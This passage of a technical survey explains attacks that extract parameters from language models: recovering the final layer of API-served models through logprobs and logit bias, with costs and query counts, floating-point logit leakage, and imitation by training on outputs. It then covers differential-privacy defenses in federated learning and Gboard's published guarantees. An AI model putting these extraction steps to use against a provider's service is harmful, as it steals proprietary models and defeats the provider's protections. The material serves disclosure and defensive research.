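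Horwitz and colleagues know of no defense, but the algebra suggests that a developer could defend against the attack by giving the base its safety training once and making every public version from the result. The attacker cannot separate the base from a change that all the versions share, so the attack would recover the safety-trained model and not the one before it. The earlier model is at risk when each version gets its safety training separately through LoRA. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released that way, and the three bases they recovered were already public.

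A developer might instead publish the weights in a disguised form. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposed TaylorMLP, which replaces some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series that approximates the same calculation. The paper tested an attack that resets the missing weights to random values and retrains them on small datasets. The attack worked poorly. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) then computed most of the hidden weights directly from the released numbers. This took under ten minutes for the largest model, Llama-2-13B, and no attack cost more than $0.22. The retraining test was inadequate because it didn't check whether the hidden weights could be calculated from the released numbers.

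### Three tokens and a width of two

A company that sells access to a language model through an API releases no weights. At each step, the model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state, where $h$ is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, which softmax turns into a probability.

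A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the width is only a few thousand, so the logits cannot vary freely. Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A hidden state $(a,b)$ gives the logits $(a,\, b,\, a+b)$, so every output lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker can learn this from the outputs without knowing anything about $W$. If two prompts give $(2,1,3)$ and $(1,3,4)$, every later output will be a linear combination of those two, such as their sum $(3,4,7)$. He never finds a third independent output, so he can infer that the hidden state has width two.

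The outputs also contain the layer itself. Put the first two side by side:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the right holds the two hidden states, which the attacker doesn't know. But $Q$ can replace $W$ if the hidden states are changed to match. Where the original model has the hidden state $(2,1)$, the changed model has $(1,0)$, and both produce $(2,1,3)$. The attacker can't distinguish the two models with any sequence of queries, and so can learn $W$ only up to an unknown invertible matrix $G$.

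With a real model, the attacker collects somewhat more than $h$ outputs and applies SVD to them. Rounding errors keep the singular values from being exactly zero, so the attacker looks for the point where they drop sharply. The number of singular values before the drop is the width, and the corresponding parts of the decomposition give $WG$.

Two groups published this attack in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested it on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because 11 of its directions are too weak to show up at ordinary precision. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, focused more on how customers could use the attack. The plane is different for every model, so a customer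 could use the plane to check which model a company is really serving.

### Getting the logits out

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full list of logits. Several returned the logarithms of the top few probabilities (logprobs). These interfaces also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens. Users need the bias to block certain words, for example. Someone with access to both features can use them to recover the full list of logits.

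Suppose an interface returns only the five highest logprobs, and the most likely token has a logit of 10 while a rare token has 3. To get the rare token into the top five, the attacker adds a bias of 20, which raises its logit to 23. Softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the two returned logprobs still differ by 13. He subtracts the 20 and learns that the rare token is 7 below the top one. Each query can measure four tokens against the top token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. To find only the model's width, he needs to measure just slightly more tokens than the width.

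The attacker learns only the differences between logits, because softmax removes their absolute level. The toy example would not work under this limitation, since it has only two differences and nothing constrains them. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the limitation has almost no effect.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
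|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the recovered layers differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 per weight after the researchers allowed for $G$. The paper's text says the full attack worked on all five models, but its notes on the results say the researchers did not run it on the last three, to keep those weights secure.

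Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two, and suggested that about 500 faulty outputs had inflated the count. Carlini and colleagues know the exact width of two related models but agreed not to publish it, so their work doesn't publicly settle the question.

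### How much of the model a layer is

The last layer of LLaMA-65B, one of the open models in the test, has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million numbers. That is 0.4 percent of the model. The share is larger in small models, at about 2 percent for LLaMA-7B. The attacker doesn't know even the last layer's numbers exactly, because the matrix $G$, which has 67 million entries, is unknown.

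The final layer cannot produce text without the hidden states, which come from all the layers before it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains that an attacker can compute the hidden state for any prompt he sends, again up to an invertible matrix, and uses these states to reconstruct hidden prompts. Knowing the hidden states doesn't help him much with the earlier layers, because they are not linear and the argument about planes fails after a single nonlinear step. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say that directly extending the attack to the whole model is probably impossible.

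The width alone is a clue to a model's size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses about that many for each token. It could have more in total if it activates only some of its parameters at a time.

### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the customary 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combine a logit bias with logprobs. According to the researchers' post, Anthropic was never vulnerable because it hadn't offered a logit bias.

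The restriction means an attacker needs more queries, but it does not prevent the attack. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can increase the bias on another token until that one is chosen instead. The smallest bias that achieves this is the difference between the two tokens' logits. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the interface returned five logprobs.

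Finlayson and colleagues point out that most of the cost is a one-time expense. Someone who has found the plane of possible outputs needs to measure only as many logits as the model's width and can calculate the rest, just as the third logit in the toy model follows from the first two. He could also publish the plane for others to use.

Removing the bias would stop these attacks, and so would replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. Carlini and colleagues also tried to fake the width by adding weak extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and feeding them random noise, which made the model appear to have a width of 1,024. Changing the architecture so that the outputs fill the whole space would also work, but would require training a new model.

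### Interfaces since 2024

Logprobs have become harder to get. In October 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. That was probably an overstatement, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues also obtained them from Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 token probabilities as the usual maximum.

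Twenty logprobs from one query can reveal the numerical format in which a model stores its logits. For example, if a format allows only multiples of 0.5 and the interface returns −0.3, −1.3 and −2.8, adding 0.3 to each gives 0, −1 and −2.5, which are all multiples of 0.5. Twenty numbers would hardly ever all fit a format by chance, so an attacker can identify the format by trying different shifts and checking whether all the results fit. Zhang and colleagues used this method to find that GPT-4 had 32-bit logits and GPT-4o had 16-bit logits, but they did not recover any parameters.

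Top probabilities obtained without a logit bias reveal much less than full logits. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves limits on what any algorithm, regardless of computing power, could recover from one set of these probabilities per position.

The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues also examines how to narrow down $G$. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts the hidden states on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the outputs leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. If the hidden state has a width of two, the ellipsoid is an ellipse, which takes five points to determine. A width of $h$ requires about $h(h+3)/2$ outputs, or 1.2 million for babbage-002.

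The method worked on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. At September 2025 prices, the outputs alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting is a bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies the computation by 64. By a rough extrapolation, it would take thousands of years for the largest of these models, and the attacker would still have only the last layer.

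*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes the newest attack, which needs no logprobs. The attacker uses a logit bias and the chosen token to find the absolute level of the logits, which softmax hides. The attack exploits rounding, which gets coarser as numbers get larger. For example, a computer that keeps three digits stores 99.4 exactly but rounds 100.4 to 100. Suppose one model gives two tokens the logits 99 and 97, and another gives them 90 and 88, so the gap is 2 in both. The attacker adds 1 to the first token's logit and 3.4 to the second's. In the second model the totals are 91 and 91.4, so the second token wins. In the first model they are 100 and 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the first token can win the tie. If it does, the attacker learns that the logits are the ones near 100.

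With 32-bit numbers, Chen and Gong recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries. They assume that the service always picks the highest-scoring token, that identical queries produce identical scores, and that the attacker knows a suitable range for the scores. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen model under each of three widely used open-source serving programs. In a separate test, they extracted a small model's complete last layer, 512 rows by 64 columns, from token choices alone, again up to an invertible matrix.

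The absolute level of the logits adds only the average of the layer's rows, which is 64 of its 32,768 numbers. The result matters more for interface design, because it shows that an interface with a logit bias can leak information that even a complete list of probabilities doesn't contain. A provider can block this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias, though the differences between logits would still be exposed.

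### Copies trained on outputs

These methods don't work when an interface returns only text, but the model can still be imitated. The imitator sends a large and varied set of prompts, collects the answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying a model's functions in this way from recovering its parameters. It also notes that imitators need fewer and fewer queries, which makes them harder to detect before they succeed.

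The copy contains none of the original's weights, however well it performs. It may have a different width, number of layers and vocabulary, and it can be wrong on kinds of input that the imitator's prompts did not cover. But it is a complete model that answers questions, so it is worth far more to a competitor than an exact copy of the last layer.

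## Adding noise to the updates

A client can obstruct every attack that relies on its messages by adding random noise to them. The noise helps only if the adversary can't average it away, and it makes the global model less accurate. Differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection a given amount of noise provides.

### The guarantee

Let $M$ be a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a training run that turns a client's records into its messages. Call two datasets neighbors if they are the same except that one contains an extra record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbors $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

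$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much leaving out a record can change the probability of any outcome. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability changes by a factor of at most 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 10$, by at most about 22,000. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit, usually one in 100,000 or less.

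*Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves how such a factor limits an adversary who is trying to tell whether a record is in the data. If he starts at even odds and $\delta$ is zero, he is right with a probability of at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, which is 73 percent for a budget of 1 and 99.995 percent for a budget of 10. The larger budget therefore guarantees almost no protection, although the added noise may still hamper real attacks.

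### Clipping and noise

Clients usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary training. For each batch, the client

1. computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, replacing $g_i$ with $g_i\cdot\min(1,\, C/\lVert g_i\rVert)$;
3. adds up the shortened gradients and adds a normally distributed random number with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter's total;
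4. divides by the batch size and takes a step as usual.

The gradient $(3,4)$ has length 5, so scaling it down to length $C = 1$ gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. No record can now contribute more than $C$, so the client can calculate how much noise it needs to hide any single record. Software then adds up the privacy loss over all steps to get the total $\varepsilon$.

In a large network, the noise is considerable. The airline network has 134,401 parameters, so its noise vector is about $\sqrt{134{,}401} \approx 367$ times as long as $\sigma C$. Dividing by a batch size of 512 reduces the noise's length to $0.72\,\sigma C$, while the averaged gradient has length at most $C$. With batches of 32, the noise would have length $11.5\,\sigma C$.

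Clipping also changes the model that the adversary is looking for. Suppose a model predicts one number for everybody, and the client's records have the values 1, 2 and 6. The prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, 3. At 3, the gradients of half the squared error are 2, 1 and −3, which sum to zero. Clipped to a length of 1, they become 1, 1 and −1, so the client lowers the prediction until it reaches 2, where the clipped gradients are 1, 0 and −1. An adversary who finds the model that this client leaves unchanged on average therefore gets 2 instead of 3.

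### One record or a whole client

DP-SGD as described protects single records. If $\delta$ is zero, a budget of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$. For a client with 600 records and a budget of 1, the factor for the whole dataset is $e^{600}$, which is effectively no protection. To protect a whole client, neighboring datasets have to differ in all of that client's records. The client then clips its entire update, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that update.

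The protection also depends on who adds the noise. A server can add it after summing the updates, which protects clients from anyone who sees only the global model, such as other clients or later users. This doesn't protect them from the server or an eavesdropper on the client's connection, who read the messages before the server adds the noise. To obstruct local model reconstruction, the client must add noise before sending its message. With secure aggregation, each client needs to add only a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the sum of the updates.

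Noise reduces accuracy more when the clients add it than when the server does. Suppose that hiding one client's update takes noise with a standard deviation of 5. In a federation of 10,000 phones, if the server adds this noise once to the sum, the average is off by about 0.0005. If every phone adds its own noise, the average is off by about 0.05, which may still be acceptable. With ten airlines, the error is about 0.5 if the server adds the noise and 1.6 if each airline does.

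### What record-level privacy leaves exposed

The guarantee still holds after any later calculation that does not use the records again. A model rebuilt from private messages is therefore as private as the messages. This is true even if the server forged the models it sent, as long as the client counts those rounds toward its privacy budget. No single record can affect the rebuilt model much, but the model can still be accurate.

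For example, suppose the local model is the average of 1,000 records with values between 0 and 10, and that average is 3. Leaving out one record changes the average by at most about 0.01. A client that releases the average with a budget of 1 can hide that change by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.014. The adversary then knows the local model almost exactly but learns hardly anything about any particular record. If the client has only ten records, it has to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which also hides much of the overall pattern.

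Attribute inference can exploit such a pattern. If smokers have much higher medical charges than other people, an adversary can guess that someone with high charges smokes, even if that person's record was never in the training data. Differential privacy limits only what the adversary learns from including the record, and that limit is fairly loose at a budget of 1. Changing a hidden field is equivalent to removing one record and adding another, so the adversary's odds can change by a factor of up to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. An adversary who would otherwise be at even odds could in principle become 88 percent sure.

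### Averaging over rounds

The one-parameter client from the earlier sections has a local model of 3 and moves halfway there in each round, so it returns 1.5 whenever it receives 0. Suppose it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reply. An active adversary can send 0 in 100 rounds and average the replies, which gives him 1.5 to within about 0.1. With 10,000 rounds the error is about 0.01. He can then send a second model repeatedly, average those replies too, and compute the 3 from the two averages.

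A passive adversary gets a similar benefit by fitting a regression to many exchanges, if he runs it in the right direction. Diana and colleagues use a version that predicts the sent models from the differences, and there noise causes an error that more data does not remove. If the sent models have mean 1 and variance 1, this client's added noise makes the estimate converge to 1.4, while the original regression of Driouich and colleagues still converges to 3.

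This benefit disappears if the total privacy budget is fixed. With normally distributed noise, $n$ messages together are as private as one message if each carries $\sqrt n$ times as much noise. A client that would add noise with standard deviation 1 to a single reply must use a standard deviation of 10 for each of 100 replies, and the average of those replies is still wrong by about 1. Similarly, the error bound for linear models shrinks in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so it stops shrinking if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

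A privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ per round gives a much weaker guarantee than $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole training run. By the simplest accounting, the per-round budgets add up to 100 over 100 rounds, so an $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing how many rounds it covers.

### Attribute inference at a budget of 1

Diana and colleagues repeated their neural-network experiments with record-level DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$. They set $\delta$ to $10^{-5}$ for the Louisiana and medical tasks and to $10^{-6}$ for the all-regions task. In each task they attacked one randomly chosen client, whereas their main results cover all clients. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses about gender in the income tasks and smoking in the medical task:

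| What the adversary used | Louisiana | All regions | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, passive | 59.34 | 50.52 | 63.51 |
| Gradients, passive, best rounds revealed to him | 77.67 | 53.83 | 91.09 |
| Last-returned model, passive | 48.69 | 58.08 | 94.19 |
| Algorithm 3, 10 forged rounds | 62.04 | 57.60 | 93.96 |
| Algorithm 3, 50 forged rounds | 71.37 | 57.25 | 94.30 |
| True local model | 79.33 | 58.53 | 94.30 |

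According to the paper's text, the passive attack beat the gradient-based one by over 30 points on all regions and 8 on the medical data. In the table, the gains are 7.6 and 30.7 points, respectively, so the text appears to have them swapped. The medical gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the gradient-based attack did much worse than always answering "nonsmoker," which would score about 80 percent.

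On Louisiana, the noise made the passive attack no better than random guessing. The two groups of clients have opposite links between gender and income, which largely cancel in the global model. The last-returned model differs from the global model by only one round of training, and the noise probably hid what that round revealed about the client.

After fifty forged rounds, the adversary's accuracy returned to 71 percent, because the client's steps add up in one direction while the noise partly cancels. The adversary may have learned little more than which of the two patterns the client follows. Record-level privacy doesn't hide the pattern, and knowing it could account for nearly all of his accuracy.

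The gradient-based attack did better than the passive model-based one on Louisiana, even though the cosine similarity between its best guesses and the client's updates was near zero. Diana and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for tuning that attack. But an adversary without the true answers would have no other obvious way to choose which rounds to use.

On all regions, even the true local model gives only 58.5 percent, compared with 78.3 percent in the main results. The noise may have stopped the network from memorizing individual people. But the random client might also have been a hard target, because these clients differ greatly in size and the attack works worse on large ones.

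Diana and colleagues don't say whether the budget covers the forged rounds. If they set the noise for 100 rounds, the client would have used a budget of roughly 1.2 after 150. They chose the clipping limit that gave the global model the lowest validation loss, but they don't report that loss, so we can't tell how useful the protected models were.

### Smoking and medical charges

The correlation between smoking and charges probably explains nearly all of the 94 percent on the medical data, so that result is weak evidence that the defense failed. In the standard public file, charges average about $32,000 for smokers and $8,400 for nonsmokers. Anyone who knows this can guess fairly well who smokes from the charges alone.

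The undefended linear models from the earlier experiment support this explanation. They also reached about 94 percent, with only around ten parameters. A model that small can't memorize several hundred people, so it must have relied on a general relation between smoking, charges and the other fields. The undefended neural networks reached 96.8 percent. The extra two or three points could have come from memorization, and about that many disappeared when the clients added noise.

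The experiment needs a baseline that contains no information from the target. The two medical clients hold random halves of the same data, so researchers could train a model on the other client's records alone and use it to guess which people in the target's records smoke. Only accuracy above this baseline would count as a leak.

### A budget of 10 and averaged records

Driouich and colleagues tested record-level DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. They also tested Mixup, in which the client trains on combinations of records instead of the records themselves. They made each combination by averaging two records. For example, a 30-year-old smoker with charges of $30,000 and a 50-year-old nonsmoker with charges of $10,000 become one 40-year-old, halfway between smoker and nonsmoker, with charges of $20,000.

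The first four rows of the table show how similar the reconstruction and the global model each are to the client's local model, as a percentage. The last three rows show the percentage of hidden attributes guessed correctly with the reconstruction and with the earlier gradient-based method.

| Task | No defense | DP-SGD | Mixup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, Flight Prices | 84.2 / 71.4 | 71.4 / 59.6 | 80.3 / 68.2 | 64.6 / 57.4 |
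| Similarity, Adult | 88.4 / 70.7 | 79.6 / 61.9 | 86.3 / 68.8 | 77.3 / 60.3 |
| Similarity, Leaf Synthetic | 78.2 / 67.3 | 72.1 / 60.4 | 76.3 / 63.0 | 71.8 / 60.1 |
| Similarity, AT&T | 57.3 / 52.8 | 52.1 / 48.4 | 54.1 / 50.4 | 50.1 / 49.6 |
| Attribute, Flight Prices | 77.2 / 73.1 | 71.3 / 66.6 | 75.1 / 72.3 | 68.6 / 65.9 |
| Attribute, Adult | 73.1 / 67.6 | 68.6 / 62.5 | 72.1 / 66.4 | 66.0 / 61.7 |
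| Attribute, Leaf Synthetic | 71.1 / 66.3 | 63.3 / 61.1 | 69.9 / 65.1 | 62.5 / 60.8 |

DP-SGD lowered the reconstruction's similarity by 5 to 13 points and the global model's by almost as much, so the reconstruction's lead hardly changed. Much of the drop may therefore have come from the noise making the shared training worse, and less from it making the messages harder to exploit. On the faces, the two defenses together nearly eliminated the already small lead.

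DP-SGD lowered the accuracy of attribute inference by 5 to 8 points. On Flight Prices, this meant that attacking the reconstruction worked about as well as attacking the undefended global model. Source inference on the same task fell from 84.3 to 76.6 percent. The recovered faces' structural similarity to the originals fell from 34.3 to 23.4 percent, while Mixup alone lowered it only to 33.7 percent.

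Mixup had little effect elsewhere too, lowering attribute inference by 1 to 2 points. Flight Prices is a regression task, yet Diana and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier preprint, later wrote that nobody had shown whether Mixup works on regression tasks.

Mixup may hide so little because averaging records can leave the client's local model unchanged, as it does in linear regression. Take three records with inputs 0, 2 and 4 and true values 0, 4 and 2. The best line through them is $1 + 0.5x$. Averaging each pair gives inputs 1, 2 and 3 with values 2, 1 and 3, and the best line is again $1 + 0.5x$. The same holds for any linear model with an intercept if the client trains on every pair, because averaging shrinks the variance of the inputs and their covariance with the target by the same factor. In a neural network, Mixup can at least make individual records harder to memorize.

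Driouich and colleagues do not report how accurate the shared models were under either defense. Mixup may not reduce accuracy on new images. *MIST* (2023), a paper on defenses against membership inference, tested Mixup on CIFAR-100 and found that it lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it on new ones, and that it weakened the membership inference attack.

### What the noise costs

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose under local differential privacy, in which each client randomizes its data before training. The clients add noise to their records, or to features extracted from them, and compute gradients from the noisy versions.

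The server tries to find out whether a client holds a particular record $T$. It forges two layers so that one unit computes

$$\max(0,\; \tau - \lVert x - T\rVert_1),$$

where $\lVert x - T\rVert_1$ is the sum of the differences between the features of $x$ and $T$. If $T$ is $(2,5)$ and $\tau$ is 1, the record $(2,5)$ activates the unit, but $(4,5)$ is 2 away and does not. The unit's bias gets a gradient only if some record activates it, so a nonzero gradient tells the server that the client has the record. A noisy version such as $(2.3, 4.9)$ is 0.4 away and still gives the record away.

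The attack fails if the noise moves the target too far from $T$ or moves another record close to $T$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the noisy records can take very many values, only the first kind of failure matters much. If the noise has a 30 percent chance of moving the target too far, the server is right at least 85 percent of the time.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate was close to 100 percent at budgets near 6. When BitRand, one of the noise mechanisms, added enough noise to push the success rate on CIFAR-10 below 80 percent, the model lost at least 20 percent of its accuracy. The bound given earlier implies that a client needs a budget below about 1.4 to guarantee a success rate under 80 percent.

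A second attack, which uses the attention layers of vision transformers, approached 100 percent at a budget of 3, where the bound allows only 95 percent. This may be because the clients in that experiment add noise to each patch of an image, so the budget for the whole image may be larger than 3.

These attacks detect records rather than rebuild a model, but adding noise to the records would also affect reconstruction. If a client draws the noise once and reuses it in every round, the adversary cannot average it away and would recover the model that fits the noisy records. In linear regression with one feature, noise with the same variance as the feature halves the feature's coefficient in that model. The noise degrades the client's contribution to the global model in the same way.

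Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, look for a general formula for this cost. They measure it by the expected squared distance between a client's true update and the one it releases. For an update with $m$ parameters, they conclude that the distance grows in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\min(\varepsilon, \varepsilon^2)}.$$

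Cutting the budget from 1 to 0.5 would quadruple the distortion, as would using a model with four times as many parameters. The theorem as stated cannot be right for large models, because it assumes that both updates have length 1. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so their squared distance can't exceed 4, however large $m$ is. The formula makes more sense for mechanisms that may release much longer vectors than they receive. The paper has no experiments and is about recovering records from gradients, so it gives no threshold at which model reconstruction fails.

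### Compression and training settings

Operators often change how clients train or communicate in order to save bandwidth, and some of these changes also affect the equations the adversary solves. For a linear model with full-batch training, each exchange gives him

$$\theta^t - \theta_c^t = W\theta^t - v.$$

A client can compress its update by sending only a randomly chosen tenth of the entries in each round. Each row of $W$ then gets an equation in only one round out of ten, so a model with 11 parameters takes about 120 rounds to reconstruct instead of 12. Many systems instead send the largest entries and save the rest to add to later updates. The reply then depends on earlier rounds as well as on the model received, so the simple rule that the adversary relies on no longer holds. Neither Driouich and colleagues nor Diana and colleagues tested compression.

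A client can also quantize its updates, rounding them to save bits. If the one-parameter client receives the models 0 and 0.5, its true updates are 1.5 and 1.25. Rounded to one decimal, the second becomes 1.2 or 1.3, and the adversary computes a local model of 2.5 or 3.75 instead of 3. An active adversary can avoid most of this error by sending models that are far apart, such as 0 and 100. If the rounding is random and correct on average, its errors also cancel out over many rounds. Neither group tested quantization.

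Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, suggest large batches as a defense against gradient inversion. But larger batches can make model reconstruction more accurate, because they reduce batch noise and the heuristic of Driouich and colleagues improves as that noise shrinks. In the tests by Diana and colleagues, however, larger batches made attribute inference slightly less accurate, both with the last-returned model and with Algorithm 3.

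Each extra local step brings the returned model closer to the client's own optimum. If the one-parameter client starts at 0 and covers half the remaining distance to its optimum of 3 at each step, it returns 1.5 after one step, 2.25 after two and 2.997 after ten. When Driouich and colleagues raised the number of local epochs from 1 to 10, attribute inference from the reconstructed model stayed as accurate or improved, while the gradient-based attack became much worse. Diana and colleagues found that the passive attack on the last-returned model was insensitive to the number of epochs, while their gradient-based attack did no better than random guessing at five epochs.

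Running fewer rounds gives the adversary fewer exchanges, and with fewer than $d+1$ an adversary generally can't solve the equations for a linear model. Driouich and colleagues tested neural networks only with 100 exchanges. Operators who cut the number of rounds usually also have the clients train longer in each one, which makes each message more useful to the adversary.

### One-shot training

In one-shot federated learning, each client communicates with the server only once. It trains to the end on its own records and sends the finished model, and the server merges the models it receives. Driouich and colleagues point out that this single message may already be the local model, so an adversary may not need many exchanges to obtain it. In the equation above, enough local steps make $W$ the identity matrix and $v$ equal to $\theta^*$, so the client returns $\theta^*$ whatever it received.

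Secure aggregation is hard to combine with merging separately trained networks. These networks usually have their hidden units in different orders, so averaging them parameter by parameter mixes unrelated units. Some merging methods match up the units first, and others use each client's network as a teacher for a new one, but both normally require the server to see the individual networks, which secure aggregation hides.

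A client could add noise to its finished model or train it with DP-SGD, using its whole privacy budget on that one message. Record-level noise would still let the adversary learn the client's overall pattern if the client holds many records. A client that stops training early sends a less overfitted model, but the adversary still receives that model without having to reconstruct it.

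## Hiding updates in a production system

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, is one of the few large federated systems whose builders have published how it works. It trains small language models on what people type and uses them to suggest words and rank corrections. Google built a proof of concept in 2017 and reached formal differential privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Google has since reduced what its own servers can access, and its newest system doesn't collect updates from phones.

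### One round on 6,500 phones

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty of these models, each with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, depending on its vocabulary. A phone can take part when it is charging and on an unmetered network. It trains the global model on its own text, clips its update to a maximum length $C$, which was 5 for the British English next-word model, and sends the result. The server adds up at least 6,500 updates, then adds noise with a standard deviation of $7C$, or 35 for this model.

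DP-SGD's strongest guarantees depend on choosing phones at random, but the server has to take whichever ones are available. Google uses a different algorithm, DP-FTRL, which arranges the noise so that less of it builds up. It groups the rounds into blocks in a binary tree and assigns one random vector to each block. The total over seven rounds combines the blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three random vectors instead of seven.

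The guarantee is stronger if each phone contributes rarely and at long intervals, so a timer keeps a phone out for one to six days after it contributes. The Spanish-language model for Spain had an estimated 4.21 million phones and used 6,500 per round, so the minimum gap between a phone's contributions could be at most about $4{,}210{,}000/6{,}500 \approx 647$ rounds. A one-day timer produced a minimum gap of 313 rounds in an earlier run, and a six-day timer raised it to 526.

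### The published guarantees

Google states its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter $\rho$. If one phone can change a total by at most $\Delta$, and the server adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The values for successive releases add up. Gboard's figures are per device, not per record, and cover a whole training run.

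If the noise is normally distributed, an adversary who starts at even odds about whether a phone's data was used in training can guess correctly with a probability of at most $\Phi(\sqrt{\rho/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The last column of the table uses this formula, which is not in the papers.

| Model | $\rho$ | Best possible guess |
|---|---|---|
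| Next word, Portugal, 2023 | 1.86 | 83% |
| Next word, Spain, 2022 | 0.81 | 74% |
| Next word, Spain, 2023 | 0.35 | 66% |
| Next word, US English with secure aggregation, 2023 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Typing decoder, English, earlier production model | 0.641 | 71% |
| Typing decoder, English, new system, 2026 | 0.215 | 63% |

Portugal has the weakest guarantee partly because it has only about 830,000 phones, so each one had to contribute more often.

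The same guarantees look much weaker when converted to $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues list $\rho = 0.89$ as $\varepsilon = 9.01$ with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. At that $\varepsilon$, the bound from the last section allows an adversary to be right 99.99 percent of the time, while the formula above, which uses $\rho$ directly, gives 75 percent. The two differ because the conversion has to cover even extremely rare outcomes. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues count more than thirty launched models, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69 at the same $\delta$.

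*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the two typing-decoder figures and describes the new privacy budget as three times smaller. That is true of $\rho$, but by the standard conversion $\varepsilon$ falls only from about 8.3 to 4.7. A US English model for a different task had also reached $\rho = 0.25$ in 2023.

### What the operator could see

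In the early years, the server received individual updates and was supposed to add them up immediately. Anyone who controlled the server could have read them first. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and showed that an attacker can use updates to recover the words a person typed with high accuracy, and largely in order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

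By 2023, noise protected the finished models, but Xu and colleagues had trained only two of them with secure aggregation, which notably slowed training. The operator could still have inspected individual updates for the others.

If the server adds the noise after summing, users must trust the operator to

- add enough noise, and never release a sum without it;
- avoid rerunning a calculation with fresh noise, which would let someone average the noise away;
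- count correctly how often each phone contributes;
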